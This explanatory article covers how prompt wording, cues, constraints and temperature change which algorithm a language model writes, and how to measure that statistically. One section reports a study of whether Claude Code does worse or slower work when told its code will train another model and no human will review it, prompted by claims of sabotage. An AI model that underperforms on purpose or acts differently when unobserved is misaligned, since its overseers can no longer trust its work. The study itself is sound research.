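# How the wording of a prompt changes the code a language model writes

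## One task, many correct programs

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict how a text continues. When someone asks it for a Python function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, it continues the request with code. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it writes any code. In a chat window, the prompt may be little more than the request. A coding assistant usually adds its maker's standing instructions, project files and the earlier conversation to the prompt.

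Several quite different programs can correctly compute Fibonacci numbers, and a model asked for a Fibonacci function has to write one of them. Which one it writes depends partly on chance and partly on the wording of the prompt. Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026) found in *The Invisible Lottery* that even wording unrelated to the task can affect the choice, for Fibonacci functions among other tasks. The choice matters because two programs that give identical answers can differ enormously in speed and memory use, and one may be more open to attack or harder to maintain. An application such as a web shop involves many such choices, most of which the person asking never mentioned.

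### Five ways to compute a Fibonacci number

The Fibonacci sequence starts with 0 and 1, and every later number is the sum of the two before it: 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on. Write F(n) for the nth number, counting from F(0) = 0. The definition is already almost a program:

```python
def fib(n):
    if n < 2:
        return n
    return fib(n - 1) + fib(n - 2)
```

This is naive recursion, in which a function calls itself without storing earlier results. To get F(5) it computes F(4) and F(3), but computing F(4) requires computing F(3) again, and the repetition multiplies at every level. Let C(n) be the number of calls needed to compute F(n). The call for n triggers all the calls for n − 1 and n − 2, so C(n) = C(n − 1) + C(n − 2) + 1, with C(0) = C(1) = 1. Adding 1 to both sides shows that C(n) + 1 follows the Fibonacci rule, starting from 2 and 2, so C(n) = 2·F(n + 1) − 1. The On-Line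 Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists this sequence as *A001595*, and OEIS's *A001595 as a simple table* gives 48,315,633 calls for n = 36. Memory is a smaller problem, since at most n calls are unfinished at any time.

Two more lines remove the repetition:

```python
from functools import lru_cache

@lru_cache(None)
def fib(n):
    if n < 2:
        return n
    return fib(n - 1) + fib(n - 2)
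```

The line above the function makes Python store each result and look it up the next time, a technique called memoization. For n = 36, the body of the function now runs 37 times. Every stored result takes up memory, and the function still builds the same chain of nested calls. By default, Python stops a program at about 1,000 nested calls, so a first request for F(5000) ends in an error.

The third program works upwards from the start of the sequence and fills a table, which avoids the nested calls:

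```python
def fib(n):
    table = [0, 1]
    for i in range(2, n + 1):
        table.append(table[i - 1] + table[i - 2])
    return table[n]
```

Each step reads only the last two entries, so the table is unnecessary and two variables will do:

```python
def fib(n):
    a, b = 0, 1
    for _ in range(n):
        a, b = b, a + b
    return a
```

For n = 36 this loop performs 36 additions, one more than it needs, against the 48 million calls of naive recursion.

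The fifth program uses the 2×2 matrix M with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), whose nth power has the rows (F(n + 1), F(n)) and (F(n), F(n − 1)). Repeated squaring reaches a high power in few steps. Squaring M² gives M⁴, squaring M⁴ gives M⁸, and so on up to M³², which multiplied by M⁴ gives M³⁶.

```python
def fib(n):
    def mul(x, y):
        return (x[0]*y[0] + x[1]*y[2], x[0]*y[1] + x[1]*y[3],
                x[2]*y[0] + x[3]*y[2], x[2]*y[1] + x[3]*y[3])
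    result, base = (1, 0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 1, 0)
    while n:
        if n % 2:
            result = mul(result, base)
        base = mul(base, base)
        n //= 2
    return result[1]
```

Each of the five programs represents an algorithm family, a class of programs that solve a task by the same method. Renaming variables or adding comments doesn't change a program's family. Narula and colleagues use these five families for Fibonacci and describe their resource use in big-O notation, where O(n) means that resource use grows at most in proportion to n, and O(1) means that it stays constant.

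| Algorithm family | Time | Memory | Work for n = 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive recursion | O(2ⁿ) | O(n) | 48,315,633 calls |
| Memoized recursion | O(n) | O(n) | 35 additions |
| Bottom-up table | O(n) | O(n) | 35 additions |
| Two variables | O(n) | O(1) | 36 additions |
| Matrix exponentiation | O(log n) | O(1) | 8 matrix products |

These running times count every addition as one step, but F(n) has about 0.7n binary digits (Dasdan, 2018, *Twelve Simple Algorithms to Compute Fibonacci Numbers*), so the additions become slow for very large n.

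Despite what the table may suggest, matrix exponentiation is not always the best of the five programs. For n = 36, its eight matrix products take 64 multiplications and 32 additions, more arithmetic than the plain loop. Nayuki's *Fast Fibonacci algorithms*, a programmer's page with Java timings from an old desktop computer, shows the matrix method overtaking the loop only at around n = 200. For n = 1,000,000, the matrix method took 28 seconds and the loop took 82. Naive recursion was already far slower than the loop at n = 40, where it took 5.98 seconds and the loop took 1.6 millionths of a second. The best choice therefore depends on how large n will get, information the request did not include.

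### From prompt to program

A model produces any of these programs one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word, a digit or a bracket. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave their model separate tokens for runs of spaces of different lengths, because code is full of indentation. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text it has written so far. The software around the model then draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text.

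The probability of a whole program is the product of these steps:

P(program | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | x₁, prompt) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁, prompt)

where x₁ to xₙ are its tokens. A prompt therefore fixes a probability for every program the model could write, a point that Garg, Israel and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Programs of Thought*, state as a formal definition. The probability of an algorithm family is the sum over all the programs that belong to it.

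Suppose, using invented numbers, that after `def fib(n):` the model gives probability 0.7 to a first line that begins with `if`, and 0.3 to `a`, the start of the two-variable loop. After `if n < 2: return n`, it gives 0.2 to a recursive `return` and 0.8 to the loop. Recursion then has a probability of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. If an extra sentence in the prompt raises that 0.2 to 0.6 and changes nothing else, the probability of recursion rises to 0.42. The change at one token triples the share of recursive programs because the tokens after it depend on it.

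Not every token affects the rest of the program that much. Garg and colleagues take a program the model has already written and redraw only certain tokens, mainly digits and operators, using the probabilities the model computed while writing it, without running the model again. In one example, a function should add the smallest positive even number to the smallest prime. The model wrote `0 + 2`, and redrawing the first digit can repair it. The method raised accuracy by up to 7% on their benchmarks, though it assumes that later tokens do not depend on the redrawn one. That assumption is often close enough for a digit, but it fails for the token that commits a program to recursion, because changing that token alone would leave a broken function.

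In a small test, Narula and colleagues measured token probabilities while OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a Fibonacci function 15 times, five times under each of three prompts. It wrote the two-variable loop every time. When the prompt told the model to act as a computer science professor, words such as "matrix" still reached peak probabilities between 76% and 99.9%. The peak was 1.2% when the prompt specified a junior developer and 7.6% when it specified no role. At 99.9% the model almost certainly printed the word, so the highest peaks probably come from comments or explanations around the code. Even so, the test shows that a prompt can change token probabilities without changing which program the model writes.

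Temperature is a setting that controls how random each draw is. The software raises every token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 a split of 0.7 to 0.3 becomes about 0.84 to 0.16. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, which should produce the same program every time, though in practice repeated requests can still return different ones. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature depends on the number of attempts. For one of their smaller models it was 0.2 with a single attempt and 0.8 with a hundred, since a higher temperature gives more varied programs and only one of them has to work.

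Users of the newest models often cannot change the temperature. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, any temperature other than the default causes an error on Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the setting. A table that a user compiled in the OpenAI forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* indicates that OpenAI's reasoning models generally do not accept it either. These models can also write reasoning before the visible answer. The reasoning consists of tokens too, and the code depends on it, so a model may well have chosen a method before it writes the first line of the function.

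### What tests check and what they leave unchecked

The standard way to judge generated code is to run it. Chen and colleagues built HumanEval for this purpose, a set of 164 short Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They argued that comparing a program's text with a reference solution works badly because many different programs do the same thing. Tests avoid this problem because they check only the output.

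From the tests comes the pass rate, or pass@k: the share of tasks for which at least one of k generated programs passes. Trying exactly k programs per task gives an unsteady figure, so Chen and colleagues generate a larger number n for each task, count the c that pass, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k programs out of n. The fraction is the chance that a random pick of k contains only failures. If 60 of 200 programs pass, pass@1 is 30% and pass@10 is already about 97%. Averaging over all tasks gives the reported score. Codex, the model in their paper, solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

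Suppose a Fibonacci test checks every n up to 20. All five programs pass. Naive recursion needs 21,891 calls for n = 20, but these took only 0.4 milliseconds on Nayuki's machine, too short for anyone running the test to notice. Narula and colleagues describe pass@k as reducing every passing program to a single bit. If a model wrote the two-variable loop in every attempt last week and naive recursion in every attempt this week, its pass rate would not change.

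A small test can also miss plain errors. One of Dasdan's twelve algorithms is a constant-time formula that uses the golden ratio. Because it relies on floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, its results are only approximate beyond n = 78, but it would pass a test that stops at 20. HumanEval had the same weakness. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added more tests per problem to the benchmark, which lowered pass rates by up to 28.9%.

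More tests help with errors of that sort, but they do little to distinguish one correct program from another. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) lists security holes, maintainability, readability, complexity and efficiency among the things that test scores leave out. Correct programs tend to behave alike however much their methods differ, so Cho and Wang (2026), in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, sort a model's attempts into groups that behave alike and pick from the largest group. With ten attempts per problem, this raised accuracy on the extended HumanEval from 75.4% to 82.6%. The method helps to find a correct program, but it puts the loop and the recursion in the same group and offers no basis for choosing between them.

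### Four parts of a prompt that can move the choice

Consider a slightly longer request for the same function:

```
You are helping with Project Phoenix, a site for students.
Write a Python function fib(n) that returns the nth Fibonacci number, for n up to 90.
Do not use recursion.
Write the function first. Afterwards, add a check for negative n.
```

The first line is a cue, a part of the prompt that does not change the task but may still influence the solution. A cue can be a role for the model to play, a project name, or the libraries a file already imports.

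The second line is the task specification, which defines what the program must do. A detail such as "for n up to 90" can rule out programs that would otherwise look acceptable. At n = 90, naive recursion would need more than nine quintillion calls, which would take over five thousand years at the speed Nayuki measured. Dasdan's golden-ratio formula would give wrong answers at the top of the range.

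A constraint is an explicit rule about how the code must be written. "Do not use recursion" is a negative constraint that rules out two of the five families; "use a loop" would be a positive one. A ban on helper functions (secondary functions that the main one calls to do part of the work) would make the matrix program awkward, since it relies on `mul`. Constraints are not always easy to distinguish from cues. Narula and colleagues placed the line "Performance Critical: Execution speed is the top priority" above a task and counted it as a cue. It states a priority but names no method, so there is no rule to check the finished code against.

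The last line splits the work into steps, which is known as decomposition. When the model writes the check for negative n, the function from the first step is already in the text it is continuing. If that function uses a loop, the second step starts from that version.

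## Measuring a change in the code and ruling out chance

To find out whether one part of a prompt affects the choice of program, a researcher keeps the task specification fixed, changes only that part, and has the model write the program many times under each version. The researcher then tests the programs, sorts them into algorithm families and compares how often each family appears. Narula and colleagues did this with prompts that combined a task specification, a cue and instructions about the output format, and they deleted the cue to get the baseline prompt. They sent every prompt five times to each of five models online, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and once to each of ten model versions run locally, all at temperature 0. In most cases this gave 35 programs per prompt.

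### The steering effect

The steering effect is the change in a family's share between two prompts that set the same task:

Δ = P(family | new prompt) − P(family | baseline prompt)

Researchers measure the change in percentage points. Computing the true probabilities would mean going through every program the model could write, so they estimate them from the shares in a sample.

In a binary tree, each item has up to two others below it. One task was to list the items of such a tree in order from left to right. A recursive function does this in a few lines. A loop can do it with an explicit stack, which is a list of items to come back to. Morris traversal avoids using memory for a stack by temporarily changing the links inside the tree. With a readability cue in the prompt, 31 of 35 programs used recursion, compared with none of 35 when the prompt had a line about scarce memory. The difference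 is 31/35 − 0/35, or 88.6 percentage points.

In the baseline, which had no cue, 19 of the 35 programs (54.3%) used recursion, so the readability cue raised the share by 34.3 points and the memory cue lowered it by 54.3. The 88.6-point difference between the two cued prompts combines both changes, so it is much larger than the effect of adding either cue alone.

The 35 programs also come from 15 model versions. A pooled shift of 34 points could mean that every model changed a little or that a third of them switched completely. Someone who uses one model needs the figure for that model.

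Researchers also have to decide which programs to count. Narula and colleagues leave programs they could not classify out of the family shares but keep them in the pass rates. They report shares both for all classified programs and for those that passed the tests. Counting only the passing programs would hide part of the shift when a cue pushes a model towards a method it often gets wrong.

### Sorting programs into families

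Reading thousands of programs by hand is impractical, so software sorts them. It first turns each program into an abstract syntax tree (AST), which represents the program's structure as nested parts, such as a function containing a loop that contains an assignment. This removes spacing and comments, and the software can also ignore variable names.

A few rules would be enough to tell the five Fibonacci programs apart. A function that calls itself is recursive, and if it also has the `lru_cache` line above it, it is memoized. A loop that appends to a list is the bottom-up table, a loop that only reassigns two variables is the two-variable version, and a loop that keeps halving n while multiplying groups of four numbers is matrix exponentiation.

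Narula and colleagues' classifier looks for patterns of this kind in a program's loops, data structures, imports and built-in functions. Each match adds to a confidence score for a family. If no family reaches 0.3, the classifier labels the program "unknown", as it did for 5.2% of programs. Raising the threshold to 0.7 increased that share to 22.9% but left the 88.6-point difference in tree traversal unchanged.

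In a check of 100 programs, agreement with the classifier's labels was 87%, ranging from about 82% for expression parsing to about 95% for tree traversal. Most disagreements were between families with similar structure, such as memoized recursion and the bottom-up table. In a second check, GPT-4o labelled 110 programs. It gave the same label for 80 and a broader or narrower name for the same method for 17. Eight were ambiguous, and five were real disagreements.

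Narula and colleagues convert the 13% error rate into a margin with the formula √(0.13 × 0.87 / n), which gives 5.7 points for 35 programs and 5.3 for 40. This is one standard error, so a 95% range would be about twice as wide. The formula also applies only if errors are random. Random errors mostly make effects look smaller. For example, if the classifier confused two families in 13% of cases, a complete switch from one to the other would appear as a change from 13% to 87%, or 74 points instead of 100.

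Errors that depend on the prompt are more dangerous. If a cue led a model to put its recursion inside a helper function, where the classifier missed it, the cue would appear to reduce recursion when it had only moved it.

### Comparing programs without naming families

A classifier of this kind needs hand-written patterns for every task, and the study covered only 11 tasks. A score for how similar two programs are works on any task. *Code Roulette* (Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues, 2026) uses a score based on the number of edits needed to turn one program's syntax tree into the other's. The score runs from 0 for completely different programs to 1 for identical ones.

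For each task, Paleyes and colleagues had a model write five reference programs from the original prompt. They then altered a growing share of the prompt, from 0 to 100%, had the model write five more programs at each level, and averaged the similarity between every new program and every reference program. They altered the prompts by replacing characters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard to imitate typos, by replacing words with synonyms, or by having Google's Gemini paraphrase the whole text. They tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, all at temperature 0. The 62 tasks included 20 well-known exercises from the practice site LeetCode, 20 that appeared there in March 2025, after the models' training, and 22 open-ended tasks that the researchers wrote.

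Typos reduced similarity the most. It fell steeply until about 60% of the characters had been replaced, then levelled off near 0.3, as expected for an unreadable prompt. With synonyms, similarity dropped sharply when the first 10% of the words changed, then declined slowly. It stayed above 0.6 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and ended just under 0.5 for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Paraphrases produced a similar curve.

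At the 0% point of these curves, the prompt is unaltered, so any difference between programs comes from chance. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash had a similarity of about 0.9 there, and the other two models were less stable. On the 22 new tasks, programs written from the same unaltered prompt had a similarity of only 0.7. Altering 10% of the prompt brought the similarity below 0.5, so the alteration accounts for a fall of a little over 0.2. Without the unaltered runs, a reader would have measured the fall from 1 and attributed a drop of more than 0.5 to the wording.

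A score that compares code structure can miss a change of algorithm. Naive and memoized recursion for Fibonacci differ by only two lines, so their syntax trees are almost the same, although the naive version is much slower. Conversely, input checks and an extra function can change the tree considerably while the algorithm stays the same. Paleyes and colleagues did not test whether the programs worked, so their curves show how much the code varies but not whether it is correct.

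Another kind of score compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes for texts. Texts with similar content get similar lists. General-purpose embeddings work poorly on code. When Paleyes and colleagues tried BERT Score, a common measure of this type, all 26,532 comparisons scored above 0.91, which left little room to tell programs apart.

Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *DivAlgo*, further trained a code embedding model on 14,195 pairs of solutions that other language models had labelled as similar or different. They then compared its scores with the judgments of six language models. Given one pair the judges considered different and one they considered similar, the trained model ranks the two correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is too unreliable for judging a single pair but can be useful across thousands of pairs.

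From the similarities between all pairs in a set, Jangra and Muresan compute the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct programs the set contains:

Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the similarity table after every entry is divided by n, the number of programs. If programs in the same group are identical and programs in different groups have a similarity of 0, the nonzero eigenvalues are each group's share of the programs. For ten programs split 9 to 1 between two unrelated methods, they are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is exp(0.095 + 0.230) ≈ 1.38. A 5 to 5 split scores 2, and ten identical programs score 1.

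The Vendi score measures only variety. If a model writes nine solutions with loops and one with recursion under one prompt, and one with loops and nine with recursion under another, both sets score 1.38 even though the steering effect is 80 percentage points. The score is therefore suited to measuring how varied a model's default solutions are, and the family shares are suited to measuring what a prompt changed.

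### How large a difference chance can produce

Even at temperature 0, a single run per prompt is not enough. Across 5,674 combinations of model, task and cue, mostly with five runs each, Narula and colleagues found that 21.1% produced programs with more than one label. In 16.5%, the programs came from at least two recognised families, and the remaining variation involved programs labelled "unknown". One known cause is that online services process requests in groups, and the grouping can cause tiny differences in rounding. When two tokens are nearly tied, such a difference can change which one the model picks, and therefore the rest of the program.

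Five identical results don't establish that a model always makes the same choice. A model that picks a family 55% of the time will pick it in all five runs about one time in twenty.

Models can also change between two batches of runs. Narula and colleagues repeated six combinations of task and cue 20 times each on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. Every batch of 20 was unanimous, but one contradicted the main experiment. With the professor role in the prompt, GPT-4o had earlier written two matrix programs, two bottom-up tables and one naive recursion. In the repeat, it wrote the two-variable loop all 20 times. If nothing had changed between the batches, the probability of such a clean separation would be one in 53,130. Narula and colleagues suggest an update to the model as an explanation, which is much more plausible than chance.

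The choice of summary figure can make the effect of chance much larger. To describe how strongly a type of cue steers a model, Narula and colleagues subtract the family's smallest share under any cue of that type from its largest. Where several families vary, they use the one with the biggest gap. This figure can never be negative, so random variation does not cancel out.

Suppose a model chooses between recursion and a loop with equal probability, whatever the cue, and a researcher tests four cues with five runs each. The number of recursive programs under one cue is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, with probabilities of 1, 5, 10, 10, 5 and 1 out of 32. The probability of getting at most 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 is therefore 1, 6, 16, 26 or 31 out of 32. The largest of the four counts stays at or below a given number only if all four do, which means raising these probabilities to the fourth power. The expected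 largest count is

E[max] = 5 − (1⁴ + 6⁴ + 16⁴ + 26⁴ + 31⁴) / 32⁴ = 5 − 1,447,330 / 1,048,576 ≈ 3.62

By symmetry, the expected smallest count is 5 − 3.62 = 1.38. The average gap between the largest and smallest counts is therefore 2.24 programs out of five, or 44.8 percentage points, even though the cues have no effect. A gap of 80 points or more occurs in about one in ten such experiments.

The same calculation for other designs shows what drives the gap. The cues have no effect in any row:

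| Cues compared | Runs per cue | Model's split | Average gap from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50/50 | 25 points |
| 4 | 5 | 50/50 | 45 points |
| 10 | 5 | 50/50 | 66 points |
| 4 | 5 | 90/10 | 23 points |
| 4 | 20 | 50/50 | 23 points |
| 4 | 100 | 50/50 | 10 points |

Narula and colleagues count a cue as steering when it changes a share by more than 15 percentage points. With five runs, the smallest possible difference is 20 points, so any difference meets that standard. In the example with four cues, 98% of experiments would meet it.

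This makes many of the moderate gaps in individual model-task combinations less convincing, but it doesn't explain the largest results. Nearly four fifths of the combinations gave the same label in every run, which leaves less room for chance. The difference between 31 recursive programs out of 35 and 0 out of 35 has a 95% confidence interval of about 71 to 95 percentage points. The true interval is somewhat wider, because five runs of one model are more alike than unrelated programs would be, but it is still far from zero.

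For the cases in between, the researcher can use a shuffle test. The researcher randomly divides the 20 programs from the four cues into four groups of five and computes the gap between the largest and smallest share. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how large a gap chance tends to produce with these programs. If the real gap is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the cue probably matters.

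### When the first result shrinks

Chance has more opportunities to affect the results of coding agents, because they read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) reports on a Shandong University experiment with the harness, which is the standing instructions, tools and memory rules around a model. In 13% of cases on the 45 hardest tasks, switching to a different harness changed whether the agent succeeded, and running the same harness a second time changed the outcome equally often. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that infrastructure settings alone can also shift scores by more than the few points that often separate the top models on a leaderboard.

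In late November 2026, several users claimed on social media that Anthropic's Claude models sabotage work on other AI systems. In *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?*, Xinya Du (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the same tasks with different framings. The plain prompt contained only the task. A second version added that the code would become training data for a new model, and a third also told the agent that no human would review it. Du measured success and effort rather than algorithm families, but used the design described above, keeping the task fixed and changing one part of the prompt.

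In the main task, the agent had to speed up a piece of a neural network by writing its own code for the graphics processor. A session counted as a success only if the code compiled, gave correct results on new inputs and ran faster than the original. The success rate fell from 0.92 with the plain prompt to 0.69 with the full framing, a drop of 23 percentage points, or 25% of the starting value.

This first run covered eight neural network architectures. On 36 held-out architectures, the gap shrank to 7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 25% worse to 11% better, so the data are also consistent with no effect. KIberblick's *Claude-Sabotage* (2026), a German article on the study, reports that the second framing did worse than the third in this larger run, which is hard to reconcile with a steady effect of stronger wording.

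A time limit probably contributed to the first result. Each session had 20 minutes, and 39% of sessions with the full framing ran out of time, compared with 5% of the plain ones. The agent took longer under the full framing, and some sessions failed because they ran out of time. Of seven interrupted sessions that had saved their code, five still passed the checks.

Du later extended the study to 855 sessions, with a 60-minute limit and a fourth framing in which a staff engineer reviews every line. Zafar (2026) reports in *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* that roughly nine in ten programs then passed under each framing. Sessions whose prompt ruled out human review still took 25% more time and 22% more steps than those with a plain prompt. On a second task, finding a bug that Du had planted in a training script, the agent succeeded in all 162 sessions.

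The evidence that the framing made the agent do more work is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made the code worse, which is weak. KIberblick also notes that comments in the first run's checking script revealed the study's purpose, and that Du had picked architectures on which the success rate could rise or fall. Nobody ran the framings on a task unrelated to AI, so the cause could be the mention of model training or the remark that no one would check the result.

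### What a sound test needs

The number of repeats should depend on the size of the effect a researcher wants to find. Starting from a share of 50%, it takes about 20 runs per prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 40 points, and about 170 runs for a shift of 15 points. Narula and colleagues calculate that 35 runs give only about a 25% chance of detecting a 15-point shift, so finding no effect with that many runs is weak evidence that there is no shift of about that size.

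Every experiment also needs a comparison in which nothing changes. The simplest way is to run the baseline prompt in two separate batches and compare them as if they came from different prompts. The difference between them shows how much variation the setup produces by itself. Alternating between prompts, rather than finishing one before starting the next, prevents an update to the model from looking like an effect of the wording.

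More runs cannot make up for too few tasks. A thousand runs of the Fibonacci task can precisely measure a cue's effect on Fibonacci functions, but not on other code. When researchers try many cues and keep the one with the most striking effect, part of that effect is often due to chance, so they should measure it again on held-out tasks. For coding agents, KIberblick recommends starting each run in a fresh session and recording test results, steps, time and cost separately, so that a run that exceeds its time limit isn't mistaken for one that produced bad code.

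Finally, the result should come with a confidence interval. For shares p₁ and p₂ from n₁ and n₂ runs, and as long as neither share is close to 0 or 100%, the usual approximation is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

If 45 of 100 programs are recursive under the baseline and 60 of 100 under the new prompt, the steering effect is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 29. This result applies to one model and one task. When the runs cover several tasks, the formula gives too narrow an interval because programs for the same task tend to resemble each other. A more accurate interval comes from repeatedly drawing whole tasks at random with replacement, keeping all their runs, recomputing the effect for each draw, and measuring the spread of the results.

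## What models write when the prompt leaves the choice open

A model's default solution is the program it writes most often when nothing in the prompt determines the method. The more often a method already appears, the less a prompt can increase its use. If it appears in 95% of programs, a prompt can raise that share by at most 5 percentage points but can lower it by as much as 95.

To see how varied unprompted code is, Jangra and Muresan compared 24 models with human programmers who had solved the same problems.

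### A thousand problems, fifty attempts each

Jangra and Muresan began with 11,690 problems from programming sites such as Codeforces, for which people had submitted 4.36 million correct solutions. They kept only the C++ programs and dropped duplicate problems and those with fewer than 20 correct solutions. That left 9,193 problems with an average of 176 solutions each.

Having a large language model compare every pair of solutions would have cost too much, so the researchers first used two cheaper measures, a code embedding and a graph of how a program's statements depend on one another. They picked solutions that were far apart on these measures, plus five random ones per problem, and formed the three least similar pairs. Two language models then judged whether the solutions in each pair used different algorithms, and a third broke ties. This produced 7,623 problems, each with a pair of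 human solutions, and 1,000 of these problems served as the test set.

One of the two judging models also labelled every solution's general approach, technique and data structures. The general approach could be greedy, which takes the best-looking option at each step, or dynamic programming, which builds an answer from stored answers to smaller problems, as the Fibonacci table does. The two solutions differ in general approach in 428 of the 1,000 test pairs. All the labels match in 80 pairs, so the filter did not always select pairs with different algorithms.

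Each model wrote 50 solutions per problem at temperature 0.8, from a prompt that asked only for a correct and efficient program. For the solutions that passed the tests, the researchers computed the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct programs a set contains. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest of the 24 models, at 4.84, while the human solutions scored 14.27. Larger sets tend to score higher, and Gemini had about 43 correct programs per problem, compared with about 27 for the human solutions. With equal numbers of programs, the scores are 4.18 and 13.29, so Gemini's score is 31% of the human score.

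The true gap may be smaller. The human pool is a small part of the 176 solutions people submitted per problem, and if it was chosen by the filter for distant programs, it is more varied than ordinary submissions. It also contains the work of many people with different habits, and style has some effect on the score. In a check on hand-made pairs, programs that behaved alike but differed in their text had an average similarity of 0.87, not 1.

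A recursive and a looping version of the same search are one such pair. The score therefore rates recursion and iteration as nearly the same, and it reveals little about choices like those between the Fibonacci programs. It better separates quicksort from bubble sort, which had an average similarity of 0.65. The choice of models also matters. Twenty-two of the 24 were open models, the oldest from 2023, and none came from Anthropic or OpenAI.

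Models also tend to use a method more often by default when it is more popular among people. Jangra and Muresan took pairs of human solutions and counted how often a model's solutions resembled each one, and how often other people's solutions did. The correlation between the two counts was 0.695.

### What brings out more variety

For three of the open models, the researchers tried several ways of getting more varied solutions. The results for the strongest, Google's Gemma 4 31B, compare equal numbers of correct model and human solutions:

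| Way of asking | Vendi score | Share of programs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.2 | 3.42 | 76.9% |
| Temperature 0.8 | 4.14 | 76.8% |
| Temperature 1.2 | 4.58 | 76.4% |
| Five solutions in one response | 7.45 | 73.0% |
| Repeated requests for a different algorithm | 8.83 | 74.2% |
| Human programmers | about 13 | – |

A higher temperature helped a little. It barely reduced the correctness of Gemma's code, but the pass rate of Microsoft's weaker Phi-4 fell from 33.5% to 27.6% between the lowest and highest settings.

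Asking for five solutions at once is a form of verbalized sampling, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as asking a model to list several answers with a probability for each, and then drawing from the list. A single request works better than separate ones because the first solution is in the model's context when it writes the second.

Repeated requests increase the variety further. After the first solution, each new prompt included the earlier solutions and asked for a fundamentally different algorithm, for five rounds. On the 412 problems where both Gemma and the human programmers had at least 25 correct solutions, Gemma reached 70.5% of the human score with this method.

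Pooling the output of many models added less variety. With equal numbers of samples, the most varied single model scored 4.32 and all 24 together scored 6.69, well below Gemma alone with repeated requests. Combining three models, all prompted in the better ways, gave 9.53, a small gain over Gemma's 8.83 for three times the computation. If different models had different defaults, the pool should have been much more varied.

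The instruction to change the algorithm appears to matter more than the number of rounds. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes an agent that edited a model's training script hundreds of times to improve the result. Five edits between rounds 250 and 290 changed different lines, but all adjusted the optimizer or the learning-rate schedule, for instance by raising the warm-up steps from 200 to 240.

### Absent or merely unlikely

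A model may still be able to write a method that never appears in 50 attempts. If the method has a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt, the chance that 50 independent attempts all miss it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Even a method with a 5% chance will be missing from all 50 about one time in thirteen.

Jangra and Muresan tested whether naming a method in the prompt changes which one a model uses. They first worked out which of two human approaches the model used by default, then gave it the labels of one approach, such as "greedy", "prefix sum" and "vector", and told it to follow exactly that. When the labels described the default, the share of solutions whose general approach matched the labels rose from 91.5% to 93.8%. When they described the other approach, the share rose from 15.4% to 34.7%, so about two thirds of the solutions still did not use the requested approach.

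A second measure is the share of problems on which ten solutions include a match for both human solutions. When the two human solutions differed in general approach, Gemma 4 31B matched both on 28.2% of problems with plain requests, 46.6% when the prompt named the approaches, and 60.8% with repeated requests for something different. Ten other human solutions matched both on 70.0%. Gemma could evidently use many of these approaches but rarely did so with plain requests. When only the data structure differed, Gemma matched both on 23.3% of problems even with repeated requests, compared with 79.6% for people.

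Jangra and Muresan conclude that the models know the methods even when they don't use them. That fits Gemma better than Phi-4, whose result on the first group of problems was 24.8% with plain requests, 26.9% with named approaches and 24.8% with repeated requests. Phi-4 may not know the second method, or it may try it and get it wrong. The measure counts only correct programs, so it can't distinguish between these two explanations.

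A model can know a well-known algorithm without having stored a copy of its code. *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?* (2026) cites a count in which only 3.6% to 20.8% of benchmark solutions appeared almost word for word in large public collections of training text. The paper itself argues that models rebuild familiar algorithms from what they learned, including in forms they never saw.

### Why defaults are narrow

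Pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, trains it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text and code. Its predictions are best when they match the frequencies in the data, so if seven in ten programs for some task use a loop and three use recursion, the ideal prediction gives the loop a probability of 0.7. Frequency also affects what a model memorizes. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025), code models were more likely to reproduce simpler snippets and those that occurred often in the training data.

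Models also favor popular libraries and languages. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, gave eight models 525 Python tasks and told them to use an outside library without naming one. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks. The models used NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, on 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. For five new projects where speed matters, such as a low-latency trading platform, the models chose Python in 58% of cases and never chose Rust, a fast compiled language. When Twist and colleagues asked the same models which language or library would be best, the answers poorly predicted what the models used. These are older models, but *What Fable Actually Chooses* reports similar concentration in Anthropic's Claude Fable, which picked Stripe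 every time it named a payments tool.

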